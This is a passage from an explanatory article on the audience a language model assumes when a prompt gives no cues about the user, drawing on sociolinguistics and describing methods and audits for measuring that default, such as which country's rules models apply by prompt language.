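# The default audience a language model assumes, and how to measure it

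## What does it mean for a language model to assume an audience?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and they usually have very little information about the people asking them questions. Each answer is written at some level of difficulty and reflects some country's laws, prices and holidays, so it suits some readers better than others. A model's *default audience*, or default user, is the user its answers fit best when the prompt (the text someone types in) gives no information about who is asking. The idea is related to older work in sociolinguistics, the study of how language varies with its social setting, where researchers have examined since at least the 1970s how speakers adapt to listeners.

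The best answer to "What colour is a football?" depends on who is asking. An American usually means a brown ball, a British reader expects a white one, perhaps with black patches, and many Australians would say red, after the leather ball of Australian rules football. "A football is brown" doesn't mention the United States, but it is a good answer only for someone who has the American game in mind. A model that lists every ball still assumes a reader, in this case someone happy to read a paragraph in reply to a five-word question.

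Questions like this are *underspecified queries*, meaning that the best answer depends on facts about the user that the question leaves out. Search engines received such queries long before chatbots did. *Exploring Query Categorisation for Query Expansion* (2015) describes searches whose intent is unclear without extra information, such as the searcher's nationality, gender or location, and notes that some search systems ask for this information while others guess it from what the user did earlier. A wrong guess is a bigger problem for a chat model because it usually returns a single text, whereas a page of search results can cover several interpretations.

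*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) puts the problem in symbols. Let E be the explicit information in the prompt and I the implicit information that a complete answer also needs. The ideal answer is y* = f(E, I), but the model receives only E. It can ask the user for the rest, or it can estimate it as Î and produce f(E, Î). The implicit information includes facts about the user. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) gives the example "What is distillation in machine learning?", where the missing fact is how much the asker already knows. When the model doesn't ask and the prompt offers no hints, the model answers as if the missing facts were those of its default user.

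A language model's estimate of who its readers are comes from training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a large body of text, much of it from web pages. They then tune it on sample conversations written by annotators and on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it produces more of what those people preferred. At each stage, the people producing the data have readers in mind. Someone who writes a web page about the start of the football season leaves out what the expected readers already know, such as which country's season it is. Annotators have to picture a user to judge whether an answer would help. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that, for one Anthropic model, most of the training text was in English and the human feedback came mainly from North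 Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census.

### The default as a prior

"Assume" need not mean that the model holds a belief about anyone. It is enough that its answers look like bets on certain users. Probability gives a convenient way to describe the bet. Write P(u) for the weight that the model's behaviour gives to each kind of user u before any evidence arrives. This *prior* is the default audience in its full form, and the default user is the one whom the resulting answer fits best. A *cue*, c, is anything in the prompt that carries information about the user, such as a name, a dialect word or a stated job. Bayes' rule says how a cue should change the weights:

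P(u | c) = P(c | u) × P(u) / Σ P(c | v) × P(v)

where the sum runs over every kind of user v. The updated weights describe the *inferred user*, the model's guess about the particular person.

Suppose a model treats the football question as if 60% of askers were American, 30% British and 10% Australian. The first cue is the spelling "colour". Say that Americans use it 2% of the time, and British and Australian writers 90% of the time. For the British user the product is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. It is 0.012 for the American and 0.09 for the Australian, so the British share becomes 0.27 / 0.372, about 73%. Now suppose the user wrote "footy" earlier in the conversation, a word with a chance of 0.1% from an American, 2% from a Briton and 20% from an Australian. (These are illustrative figures, and multiplying them this way treats the two cues as independent once the country is fixed.)

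| User | Prior | After "colour" | After "footy" as well | Best colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 60% | 3% | under 0.1% | brown |
| British | 30% | 73% | 23% | white |
| Australian | 10% | 24% | 77% | red |

The best single answer changes from brown to white to red, although nobody has mentioned a country. Researchers call it *implicit personalization* when a model changes its answer in this way because it has inferred something about the user that it was never told.

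The example also shows how hard it is to write a prompt with no cues about the user. The spelling in the question above was already evidence against an American user, and writing it in English is evidence against a user from most of the world. So the default user is an idealisation that experiments can only approximate.

In the table, the model's prior puts 40% on people who would want an answer other than "brown", yet a model that always gives the most likely answer will reply "brown" to every cue-free version of the question. A model can therefore answer every time for an audience that its prior only modestly favors. Feedback training may strengthen this effect, since Durmus and colleagues note that models trained on human feedback tend to spread their probability over multiple-choice options less evenly than models that have only learned to predict text. The prior reflects who wrote the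 training text and who rated the answers, and nothing in training guarantees that it matches the people who use the model.

### Addressee, character and opinions

Who a model addresses, what character it plays and whose opinions it reproduces are separate questions, but discussions of bias in chatbots often conflate them. Asking for an explanation of the tides in a pirate's voice changes the character, but the explanation could still be addressed to a ten-year-old or an oceanographer.

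Durmus and colleagues set out to study opinions, but their experiments also help to distinguish the views a model reproduces from the audience it assumes. They gave their model 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys and compared its answers with those of people in each country. With the questions as originally written, the answers came closest to public opinion in the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. This finding concerns whose views the model reproduces and doesn't settle whom it is addressing, since a writer can hold American views and explain them to a reader in Jakarta. The model's answers could also differ greatly from Americans' on individual questions. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of American respondents chose it.

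In another condition, the prompt asked how someone from a named country would respond. This changes the character the model plays. For Russia, the model answered "morally unacceptable" 73.9% of the time when asked about sex between unmarried adults, compared with about 31% of actual Russian respondents and 0.8% for the model without the instruction. Its answers were closer to a caricature of a Russian than to a sample of Russians. A user who writes "I'm from Russia" is instead telling the model about the addressee. A good reply to that user might mention Russian law or Russian holidays, but the model has no reason to adopt Russian opinions.

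The researchers also translated the questions. A question in Russian is strong evidence of a Russian-speaking reader, yet the model's answers stayed closer to American and European opinion than to Russian opinion. So a clear cue about the reader doesn't necessarily change the opinions a model expresses. This result comes from one 2023 model, but the distinction between whom a model is addressing and what opinions it expresses applies to any model.

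### How speakers design talk for listeners

People face the same gap between what they say and what a listener needs, and they mostly handle it without noticing. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A simplest systematics for the organization of turn-taking for conversation*, call this skill *recipient design* and define it as the many ways in which a person's talk shows "an orientation and sensitivity to the particular other(s)" taking part. They found it in the choice of words and topics, the order in which things come up, and how conversations start and end. One detail of their work on turn-taking is relevant to chatbots. Listeners can interrupt, and someone who signals a problem of understanding may get the next turn even if another person started speaking first, so a speaker who has misjudged the audience tends to find out within a sentence or so.

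The psychologists Clark and Murphy argue in *Audience design in meaning and reference* (1982) that listeners work out what a speaker meant by relying on *audience design*, the speaker's shaping of each utterance for specific listeners. In an experiment they describe, a researcher showed students a photograph of President Reagan standing beside his budget director, David Stockman. When asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", students named Reagan. When asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", nearly all took the question to be about Stockman, and only two of twenty thought it was about Reagan. Both questions used the words "this man", but the students identified the man by reasoning from what the questioner could expect them to know.

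That reasoning needs *common ground*, the knowledge and beliefs that speaker and listener can each assume the other shares. Clark and Murphy say people get it from experiencing something together, from what has already come up in the conversation, and from belonging to the same community, such as Parisians or experimental psychologists. At the first message, a chat model has shared no experience with the user and has only one line of conversation, though stored notes from earlier chats would add a little where a product keeps them. The remaining source is community, and the user hasn't named one. The person who typed the football question probably thought it was clear, because it is clear in their own community.

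The best-known theory of how style depends on audience came two years later, in 1984, when the New Zealand sociolinguist Allan Bell argued in *Language style as audience design* that people vary their speech mainly in response to whoever is listening. The standard view at the time was that people speak more formally the more closely they monitor their own speech. Bell's best evidence against this came from newsreaders in New Zealand's public broadcasting system, who read the news on different stations from the same suite of studios. In one comparison, all four newsreaders used a more standard pronunciation of the "t" between vowels on the station with the higher-status audience. The reader, the setting and the news were the same on both stations. The newsreaders were unlikely to have monitored their speech systematically more closely on one station than on the other, so the audience was the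 obvious remaining explanation.

Bell ranks listeners by whether the speaker knows they are there, accepts them as participants and speaks to them directly. The *addressee* meets all three conditions. An *auditor* is an accepted participant whom the speaker isn't addressing. An *overhearer* is someone the speaker knows is there but hasn't accepted as a participant, and an *eavesdropper* is someone the speaker doesn't know is there. Bell predicts that listeners lower in this ranking have less influence on how the speaker talks. In a study of a Hawaiian creole speaker, the man's speech shifted towards standard English by 62% on average when an outside investigator was the addressee, and by 29% when the investigator was an auditor. Bell admits that the data on auditors are slight and that he had no such figures for overhearers.

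Ranking the person addressed above other listeners can cause problems when remarks are public. Jimmy Carter's 1976 interview with *Playboy* included earthy remarks that suited the interviewer and probably the magazine's readers but upset many voters who heard about them later. Chatbots also have other listeners, such as the company that deploys the system or anyone who later sees a screenshot. Some of the caution in chatbot answers on medicine or politics may serve those people more than the person asking.

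Speakers also adjust their speech towards absent groups they want to identify with, which Bell calls *referee design*. For example, British pop singers put on American accents for British audiences, and New Zealand newsreaders leaned towards BBC English. The nearest counterpart for a chat model is perhaps the annotator, whose preferences shaped the answer but who will never read it. The comparison is loose because referee design depends on the speaker's wish to belong, while annotators' preferences can shape a model whether or not it has such a wish.

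The most useful part of Bell's paper for understanding the default audience is a short discussion of shop assistants. The linguist William Labov had earlier visited three New York department stores of different standing and got staff to say words with an "r" after a vowel. Their pronunciation varied with age and race, but twice as much with the store, even though the customer was always the same. Bell takes this to mean that in a brief encounter staff speak to an "ideal client", the sort of person who normally shops there, and adjust to the real one only if the conversation lasts. A travel agent's assistant in Cardiff, who had longer conversations, moved on average about 55% of the way from her own pronunciation towards that of clients from classes below hers. Bell suspects that even she may have started in much the same style with everyone. In a language model, the ideal client corresponds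 to a default user, and the assistant's later adjustment corresponds to replacing that default with a user inferred from cues.

### Converging on the wrong person

Bell built on what is now called communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles had been developing since the early 1970s. In this theory, *convergence* means adjusting one's speech or manner to be more like the other person's, and *divergence* means accentuating the difference. Giles, Coupland and Coupland's *Communication, context, and consequence* describes an experiment in which people learning Welsh answered survey questions from a very English-sounding speaker. When he called Welsh a "dying language with a dismal future", they broadened their Welsh accents. Researchers have since looked for convergence in language models.

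People adjust their speech toward how they believe their listener talks, and that belief may be wrong. In one study, bilingual children in Thailand used Chinese-influenced pronunciation with an interviewer who looked ethnically Chinese but spoke standard Thai. In other studies, pairs of speakers of different status started out sounding alike but diverged, because each tried to accommodate the other by shifting toward how they expected the other to talk. This is also the main risk when a language model replaces its default user with an inferred one. The model can respond to a real cue, try to accommodate the user, and still give an answer that is further from what the user needs.

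In *Communication Accommodation Theory*, Giles and Gardikiotis (2025) define over-accommodation as adjustment that the other person perceives as more than they want, and under-accommodation as adjustment that falls short of what they want. They apply both terms to AI systems. An answer written for the default user under-accommodates everyone who differs from that user in a way that matters to the question, while a reply that relies too heavily on a guess about the user's identity over-accommodates. The standard human example of over-accommodation is a nurse using baby talk with elderly patients. Giles and colleagues report that patients who could manage for themselves found it demeaning, while some of those with much lower abilities found it comforting. Because the same adjustment can suit one listener and not another, measuring how much a speaker adjusts doesn't show whether the adjustment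 was right.

### Why the default is hard to see

Linguists call the ordinary member of a pair *unmarked* and the one that needs a special form *marked*. For example, "lion" can refer to the whole species, while "lioness" refers only to the female. Clark and Murphy discuss a related case, in which people use a general word for typical members of a category but a more specific name for untypical ones. People will call a sparrow "the bird", but they call a penguin "the penguin" because "the bird" might suggest something that flies and sings.

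Readers can be unmarked in the same way. *Exploring Query Categorisation for Query Expansion* cites a query from TREC, a standard collection for testing search systems, in which "foreign" means outside the USA. The writer had no need to say so. Similarly, an American reader finds nothing missing from "A football is brown", and only someone who expected white would notice that it assumes an American audience. This is awkward for developers because a rater who resembles the default user will mark the answer correct, and that rating doesn't train the model to add "in the United States".

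Adding the phrase everywhere also causes a problem, because extra detail implies that the detail matters. In Clark and Murphy's example, a woman with only one car says "My Ferrari is out front", and everyone thinks she is showing off. Telling an American that "in the United States, a football is brown" sounds as if some other football were under discussion. Spelling out the default makes the answer clearer to outsiders but slightly odd to the people it was written for.

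### One set of weights, many readers

Theories of human conversation apply only partly to chat models. Accommodation theory explains convergence largely by speakers' motives, such as wanting approval or wanting to be understood. A model trained on human ratings has learned to produce what raters approved of, which could lead to similar behaviour, but it would be rash to infer the same motives from that behaviour. A chat model's misjudgements about its audience are also harder to correct. In conversation, a listener can frown or interrupt, and the speaker can stop partway through. A chat model normally finishes its answer before the user can object, and a user who doesn't know that a better answer existed has no reason to object.

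A language model is more like a broadcaster than a conversational partner. One set of weights, the numbers learned in training, produces answers for millions of people, much as one newsreader speaks to a whole country. Bell describes the mass audience as both powerful and helpless, because listeners together can put a station out of business by switching off, but no single listener can change how the news sounds. A person outside a chatbot's default audience has about as little influence over that default as a single listener has over the news.

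A chat model can still adapt to its audience, because it writes a separate text for each user. By the second or third message, there may be enough cues for it to adjust to the user as the Cardiff assistant did. Its first answer is most like a broadcast, but there the broadcaster has one advantage. Bell could describe each station's listeners from a sample survey. Developers can study their users too, but they set most of a model's defaults before those users have typed anything, using text that other people wrote for other readers.

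## How can an assumption be measured when the model never states it?

If a model's default audience affects its answers, those answers should contain traces of it. Researchers can look for the default audience in at least five ways: remove cues about the audience from a question and work out whom the answer suits, make the model give a single answer, compare its ordinary answer with its answers for stated audiences, have it write the user's message, or ask it who its answer is for. All five use only the text a model produces, unlike linear probes, which read its internal activations.

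### Withholding the cue

A researcher can ask the model a question whose correct answer differs between users, such as how much notice a landlord has to give, after removing every hint about who is asking. A person then records which users the answer would be right for. Over many questions, the share of answers that suit each kind of user gives a rough estimate of the model's default audience.

Wang and Suresh (2026) used this method in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* to find out which country's rules models apply. They chose 60 topics in law and public administration and removed country names, statutes, named agencies and local terms, leaving short phrases such as "Legal protections against discrimination". An annotator who couldn't see which model had written an answer then labelled it with the country whose rules it relied on. Some answers named the country, while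 others mentioned an institution that identified it, such as the IRS, the American tax agency. Other labels covered answers that compared several countries, kept to general principles or refused. A second coder relabelled 150 of the 2,520 answers and agreed with the first on 83.3% of them.

These shares don't measure the model's prior directly. A model that gives Americans a weight of 60% can still write for Americans every time, as with the brown football. Wang and Suresh also set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, to 0.1, so the models nearly always produced their most likely answer. Asking each question many times at a higher temperature would show more of the prior's spread.

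### Forcing a single answer

When a question has no cues, models often hedge by listing the rules of several countries or saying that rules vary. This may be a good answer, but it hides which country the model would have chosen. The simplest remedy is to add an instruction. When Wang and Suresh added "Give only one answer: state your single best response", the share of answers comparing several countries fell below 1%. Many answers still named no country, because a model can give one direct answer in general terms.

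A forced answer isn't necessarily the default that hedging had concealed. If the instruction only removed hedges, and did so evenly, each country's share of the answers that relied on one country's rules would stay the same. For American-developed models questioned in English, the American share of these answers fell from 95.9% without the instruction to 75.9% with it. Perhaps the models had hedged mostly on topics where their default was less American, or perhaps the instruction itself changed their choice. Wang and Suresh call the forced condition a "commitment test", which seems the right way to read it, and an audit should report results both with and without the instruction.

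### Comparing the answer with answers for stated audiences

A third method is to ask a question without context, ask it again for several stated audiences, and find which of those answers is closest to the first answer. The researcher then doesn't have to decide whom an answer suits.

The answer to "What's the best time of year to paint the outside of a house?" depends on the local seasons and rains. A tester can ask a model this question 20 times with no context, then 20 times after each of "I'm American", "I'm Australian" and "I'm Indian". An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The *cosine distance* between two answers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is 0 when the lists point in the same direction.

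Write d(0,u) for the average distance between an answer without context and an answer for audience u. Part of this distance is noise, because a model that samples its words will answer the same prompt differently each time. The average distance between two answers without context, d(0,0), is the *noise floor*. Each stated audience has its own floor, d(u,u). The corrected distance subtracts the average of the two floors:

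D(u) = d(0,u) − ½ [d(0,0) + d(u,u)]

If every embedding has length one, D(u) estimates half the squared distance between the average answer without context and the average answer for u. So it is close to zero when the averages coincide, however much the individual answers vary. The figures below are invented, with a floor of 0.10 for the answers without context.

| Stated audience | d(0,u) | d(u,u) | D(u) |
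|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Australian | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Indian | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The answers given without context are closest to those for an American audience, and most of the raw distance of 0.13 between them is noise. To test whether the remaining 0.03 is also noise, we can pool the 40 answers from the "no context" and "American" runs, split them at random into two groups of 20, recompute D, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the random groups rarely produce a value as high as 0.03, saying "I'm American" does change the answer slightly. This example covers only one question, and the default audience for house painting may differ from the default for tax or medicine, so a real study needs many questions.

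Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, give a good template for the resampling step. To study how user profiles change models' answers to a survey of values, they asked each model the questions 20 times without a profile and took its most common answer to each. They also checked how much their results for GPT-5.1 varied between runs. Adding a profile raised the correlation between the model's answers and people's real answers by 0.029, about seven times the standard deviation across five repeat runs (0.0043).

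Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, applied the distance method to demographic traits. Five models wrote what one character would say to another in 100 social scenarios, with and without a description of each character's demographics. Tan and Lee took the smallest distances as evidence of a "default persona", a middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, white, atheist man with centrist views. This persona combines traits of the speaker and the listener. For example, "atheist" describes the speaker, and the results for the listener's religion were mixed. Because the listener was a character and not the user, the experiment is only indirect evidence about a chatbot's default audience.

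Tan and Lee also set the temperature to 0, so that each model always chose the most likely next word. Repeated runs are then almost identical, but a trivial change to the prompt can still produce a quite different answer, so repeated runs understate the noise floor. Adding an irrelevant sentence, such as "I'm writing this on a Tuesday", and measuring how much the answer changes would give a better estimate in such experiments.

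### Why the nearest audience may not be the default

A small distance can mean that the stated group is the default, or that the model made no use of the cue. Suppose a fourth set of prompts begins "I'm left-handed" and gives a D of 0.01, the smallest distance in the table. The model has ignored a fact that has no bearing on painting a house, so the result doesn't show that the default user is left-handed.

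This ambiguity affects published conclusions about traits that matter more. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) reports that assigning models a male persona did not significantly shift their answers to economic questions from baseline, and interprets this as evidence that their default frame is "male". That may be right, but being male is unmarked in many contexts, so the word "male" may have given the models no usable information.

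Comparing the answers for different stated audiences helps separate the two explanations. If answers for Americans are far from answers for Australians, the model is using nationality, and default answers close to the American ones suggest that it assumes an American reader. Distance from the default can't show whether the model assumes a left-handed or right-handed reader if its answers for both are the same. Questions whose correct answers are known to differ between the groups also help.

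Large distances can also be misleading. People rarely mention a trait unless they think it matters, so a model may treat any stated trait as a request to talk about it. If a user says "I'm Indian", the model might add a paragraph on repainting before Diwali to advice that already suited an Indian reader. Part of the distance would then come from mentioning nationality at all.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) show how much the form of a cue can matter in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They gave three models a total of 14.8 million prompts with questions about health, salaries and the law. They signalled the user's race through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and measured how each cue shifted the answers from those given without it. The shifts for Black and White users had a correlation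 of about 0.98 when both groups were signalled in the same way, compared with about 0.66 for the same group signalled in different ways.

The similarity between groups is partly reassuring, because Tonneau and colleagues had chosen questions whose right answers didn't depend on race. But it also means that much of the distance from the default may come from the presence of a particular kind of cue, whichever group it signals. Ranking audiences by distance is therefore safer when several kinds of cue give the same ranking. The choice of names mattered much less. Three lists with few names in common produced shifts that correlated at about 0.99, so adding another kind of cue is more useful than adding more names.

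### Letting the model write the user's message

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing whose turn it is. Normally the software puts the user's message after the marker that opens the user's turn. If the software ends the text at that marker, the model will predict a user message itself. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used this to produce training data by having Llama-3-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, write 4 million instructions and then answer them. In the set produced by the larger version of the model, more than half the messages asked for information. Creative writing, requests for advice, planning and mathematics came next.

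The same trick can serve as a measurement. If q is a message and u a kind of user, the model in effect draws messages with probability

P(q) = Σ P(q | u) × P(u)

where the sum runs over all kinds of user. This is probably the closest any of the five methods comes to sampling the prior. A researcher can collect a few thousand messages and count how many mention dollars, school homework or a job in software. There is no question from the researcher to carry an accidental cue, though other instructions still matter. Xu and colleagues could make the model write mathematics problems, or messages in Chinese, by changing the *system prompt*, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation.

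But some of a model's output may be left over from training and have little to do with the users it expects. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave models minimal prompts with no topic. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time, while Alibaba's Qwen models often produced multiple-choice questions. Few people open a chat with a multiple-choice question, but such questions are common in the tests developers give models. A count of topics therefore partly reflects the training material.

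Sampling only the most likely user message would also be a poor way to measure the assumption. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open-weight models answer a question and then write the user's next message. At temperature 0, five of the eight Qwen3.5 models never wrote a genuine follow-up on a set of school mathematics problems. Typical failures were repeating the original question and continuing as the assistant. At temperature 1, a mid-sized Qwen3.5 model wrote genuine follow-ups 22% of the time, up from zero at temperature 0. Larger models solved more of the problems but weren't reliably better at writing follow-ups.

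When developers test a chatbot with a model standing in for the user, the model's messages may be plausible but still sound more like an assistant than a user. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) discusses this "assistant bias". Real users tend to write shorter, less formal messages and explain less. When a model had to write a request for help with flat-pack furniture, it asked the assistant to review the manual, organize the parts and tools, and make sure everything fitted securely. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that models tuned to follow instructions were particularly bad at predicting how real people begin a conversation, and that models trained on users' messages did much better.

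The user a model assumes may well be unrealistic, so a mismatch with real users doesn't by itself discredit the method. But a formal, carefully structured message might reflect the model's own habits as an assistant rather than the user it assumes. Facts in the messages, such as a currency or a job, are probably better evidence than style. The method also needs control over the turn markers, which researchers have with open-weight models but usually not with closed ones.

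### Asking the model whom it has in mind

The easiest method is to ask the model. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model read someone's query and list ten expectations the person probably has about the reply, with the most important first. A similar prompt could ask for the person's country or level of expertise. An assumption the model states in this way is a *verbalized assumption*. This method can reveal assumptions that a coder wouldn't have thought to look for, and it works on closed models.

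A model prompted for ten expectations will normally list ten, whether or not any of them affected its answer. It might also respond that there is no way to tell where someone asking about house paint lives, and then recommend painting in a season that suits Ohio. Stated assumptions therefore need to be checked against the model's answers. One check is to collect the stated countries for many questions and see whether they predict the countries that human coders find in the answers. Another is to replace the stated assumption with a different one and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

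### Does the inferred user cause the answer to change?

Locating a default is a different problem from showing that a model's guess about the user affects its answer. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, who also start from the colour of a football, treat the second problem as one of cause and effect. Their causal graph has four variables:

- X, the text the user typed
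- S, its meaning
- B, the background the model infers for the user
- Y, the answer

Arrows run from X to S and from X to B, and then from both S and B to Y. Implicit personalization takes place if B has an effect on Y. If Y is a number and B has two values, the effect to be estimated is the *average treatment effect*:

E[Y | do(B = 1)] − E[Y | do(B = 0)]

Here E means the average, and "do" means setting B from outside while leaving the rest of the system alone. Simply comparing answers to British and American users wouldn't be enough, since the two groups also ask about different things, and the comparison would mix the effect of B with the effect of S. Answers in free text have no useful average, so Jin and colleagues ask more generally whether the whole distribution of answers changes. Implicit personalization exists if, for some pair of backgrounds,

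P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁))

Nobody can type a value for B into a chatbot, because B is a guess somewhere inside the network. Jin and colleagues considered finding it there and changing it to be beyond the interpretability methods of the time. They used an *indirect intervention* instead:

1. Choose two backgrounds, such as American and British.
2. Take a question written as someone with the first background would write it.
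3. Rewrite it as someone with the second background would, keeping the meaning the same.
4. Put both versions to the model and compare the answers.
5. Repeat this for many questions.

For numerical answers, a randomization test takes the difference within each pair and randomly reverses its sign thousands of times, to show how large an average difference chance alone would produce. For free text, the pairs are scored for similarity from 0 to 1, and a sign test checks whether significantly more than half of them fall below a chosen threshold. The result depends heavily on that threshold. Since two answers to the same prompt are rarely identical, the natural choice is the similarity between repeated answers to the same prompt.

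Jin and colleagues used 1,650 questions and swapped marker words such as "color" and "colour" or "metro" and "tube". The average similarity between paired answers ranged from 0.83 to 0.85 across the seven models, and the test detected implicit personalization in all of them.

The indirect intervention works only if rewriting changes the apparent background and nothing else, which is hard to achieve. In another of their studies, GPT-4 rewrote essay questions in African-American English, and in the printed example, "Use specific reasons to support your answer" became "Why you say that?" Any difference between the resulting essays could come from the vaguer instruction. The graph also leaves out any direct effect of the text on the answer, but a model might copy a user's spelling without inferring anything about the user. Copying would make two answers less similar even if B stayed the same.

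Jin and colleagues point out that the model may not infer the background they intend, which would lead them to underestimate the effect. If a model doesn't connect "colour" with Britain, the test can find no effect even though the model would treat a user it knew to be British differently. A null result is therefore ambiguous in the same way as a small distance. The model may not have made the inference, or it may have made the inference without using it.

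### No prompt is neutral

All five methods need a starting prompt without cues, but even the football question contained some. One topic in Wang and Suresh's audit is "unemployment insurance and its coverage". It names no country, but "unemployment insurance" is the usual term in the United States, while a British person would more likely ask about unemployment benefit. Removing every such term leaves prompts that read like encyclopedia headings, which real users seldom type and which may themselves lead to general answers.

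Editing a prompt can't remove the cue given by its language. Wang and Suresh asked models about the same topics in English and in Chinese, and found that the language affected which country's rules the models used. It therefore makes little sense to describe a model's default country without naming the language of the prompt. The comparison doesn't isolate language perfectly, because translation also changes the wording.

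Researchers may not know the model's full input, because companies that provide models over the internet can add system prompts that outsiders never see, including instructions about location. For this reason, Wang and Suresh call their plainest condition "no added prompt" and present their results as facts about deployed products, not about the underlying weights. Anyone testing a chatbot through an ordinary account should also switch off stored memories and personal settings.

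Whoever labels the answers also has defaults. An American coder might read "file by April 15" as a general statement about taxes. So might a model acting as judge, and if it was trained on much the same text as the model under test, both could miss the same assumptions. Wang and Suresh used human coders to avoid this, but people from one country can also miss the same assumptions. Coders from several countries would be better, particularly for deciding that an answer is "generic". Automatic distances have a related weakness, because an embedding can register a change of tone as a large difference. In Tan and Lee's scenarios, some of the largest distances came from elderly speakers who called young listeners "honey" or "kid".

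### Compared with whom?

To criticize a measured default, we have to compare it with what the default should be. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot's users are 50% American, 30% Indian and 20% Australian, and that it writes for Americans whenever a prompt gives no cue about the user's country. Its answers to those prompts suit 50% of users. If it instead picked a country at random in proportion to its share of users, only 38% would get an answer that suited them (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). So when a model must give a single answer without asking, writing for the largest group serves the most people, even though it looks like a bias against everyone else. Matching the shares of users would spread the errors more evenly, but there would be more of them.

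Someone who compares the assumed audience with all possible users would judge the same chatbot more harshly, since Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. A third view is that the model shouldn't assume any country without saying so. Wang and Suresh take roughly this position for legal and administrative questions, recommending that models ask where the user lives or say which country an answer covers. By that standard, an unlabelled answer for Indians is as much a failure as one for Americans. The standard makes sense for questions about tax, but users would find it tiresome when asking about the colour of a football.

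Judging a default by a product's actual users seems the most practical choice, but outsiders rarely know who those users are. The default can also affect who uses the product. If Indian users leave because they keep getting advice meant for people in Ohio, the remaining users will be more American, and the same default will look like a better choice.

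## Which country does a model assume when the question names none?

The country depends mostly on the language of the question. When someone asks in English about tax or employment law, models that apply one country's rules usually apply US rules. When the question is in Chinese, they nearly always apply China's.

The most detailed evidence comes from the audit by Wang and Suresh. They gave their 60 legal and administrative prompts to four models from American developers (Llama-3.1-8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three from Chinese developers (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat). Each model answered every prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese under three conditions: with no added system prompt, with an instruction to be helpful, direct and concise, and with the demand for a single answer. This produced 2,520 answers. The table gives the percentage that relied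 on each country's rules.

| Developers | Language | System prompt | US | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | English | none | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| American | English | single answer | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| American | Chinese | none | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| American | Chinese | single answer | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
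| Chinese | English | none | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| Chinese | English | single answer | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Chinese | Chinese | none | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| Chinese | Chinese | single answer | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

Across all seven models, requiring a single answer raised the share of English answers that used American rules from about 24% to 74.5%. The share of Chinese answers that used Chinese rules rose only from 51% to 53.3%. The developer's nationality mattered much less than the language of the prompt. When required to give a single answer, the Chinese-developed models used American rules for English prompts more often than the American-developed models did.

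### How firm are the audit's numbers?

Wang and Suresh measure the effect of language with two gaps, each a difference between shares of answers:

China gap = p(China | Chinese prompt) − p(China | English prompt)

US gap = p(US | English prompt) − p(US | Chinese prompt)

For American-developed models with no added prompt, the China gap is 42.5 percentage points and the US gap is 28.3, where a gap of zero would mean that language made no difference.

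The 2,520 answers aren't independent, because answers from the same model tend to resemble each other, as do answers to the same prompt. Wang and Suresh therefore estimated the uncertainty with a *cluster bootstrap*. They drew models at random, with replacement, from each group of developers, drew prompts the same way from each subject area, recomputed the gaps, and repeated this 5,000 times. The middle 95% of the results ran from 17.1 to 65.0 points for that China gap and from 17.1 to 40.4 for the US gap. These intervals are wide because each group contains only three or four models, so the size of the effect in another model is hard to predict. The direction is much more certain, since all the intervals stayed above zero and both gaps were positive in each of the seven models under each of the three conditions.

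The coding was fairly reliable too. Two coders can agree by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the six labels, kappa was 0.78 and raw agreement was 83.3%, which together imply chance agreement of about 24%. Kappa was 0.72 for the simpler decision of whether an answer relied on a single country. But one person labelled the full set, so any consistent habit of that coder affects every figure in the table.

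A bigger problem is that language isn't the only clue to the user's location in the Chinese prompts. They use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. The prompt on administrative appeals also uses the mainland legal term, *xingzheng fuyi*, rather than Taiwan's equivalent, *suyuan*. A model that answers with mainland rules may be responding to those cues, and a question in traditional characters might well get a different answer.

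### A default that the model often doesn't act on

The low American share without an added prompt might suggest that the models had only a weak default. But the share combines two quantities:

P(US answer) = P(one country) × P(US | one country)

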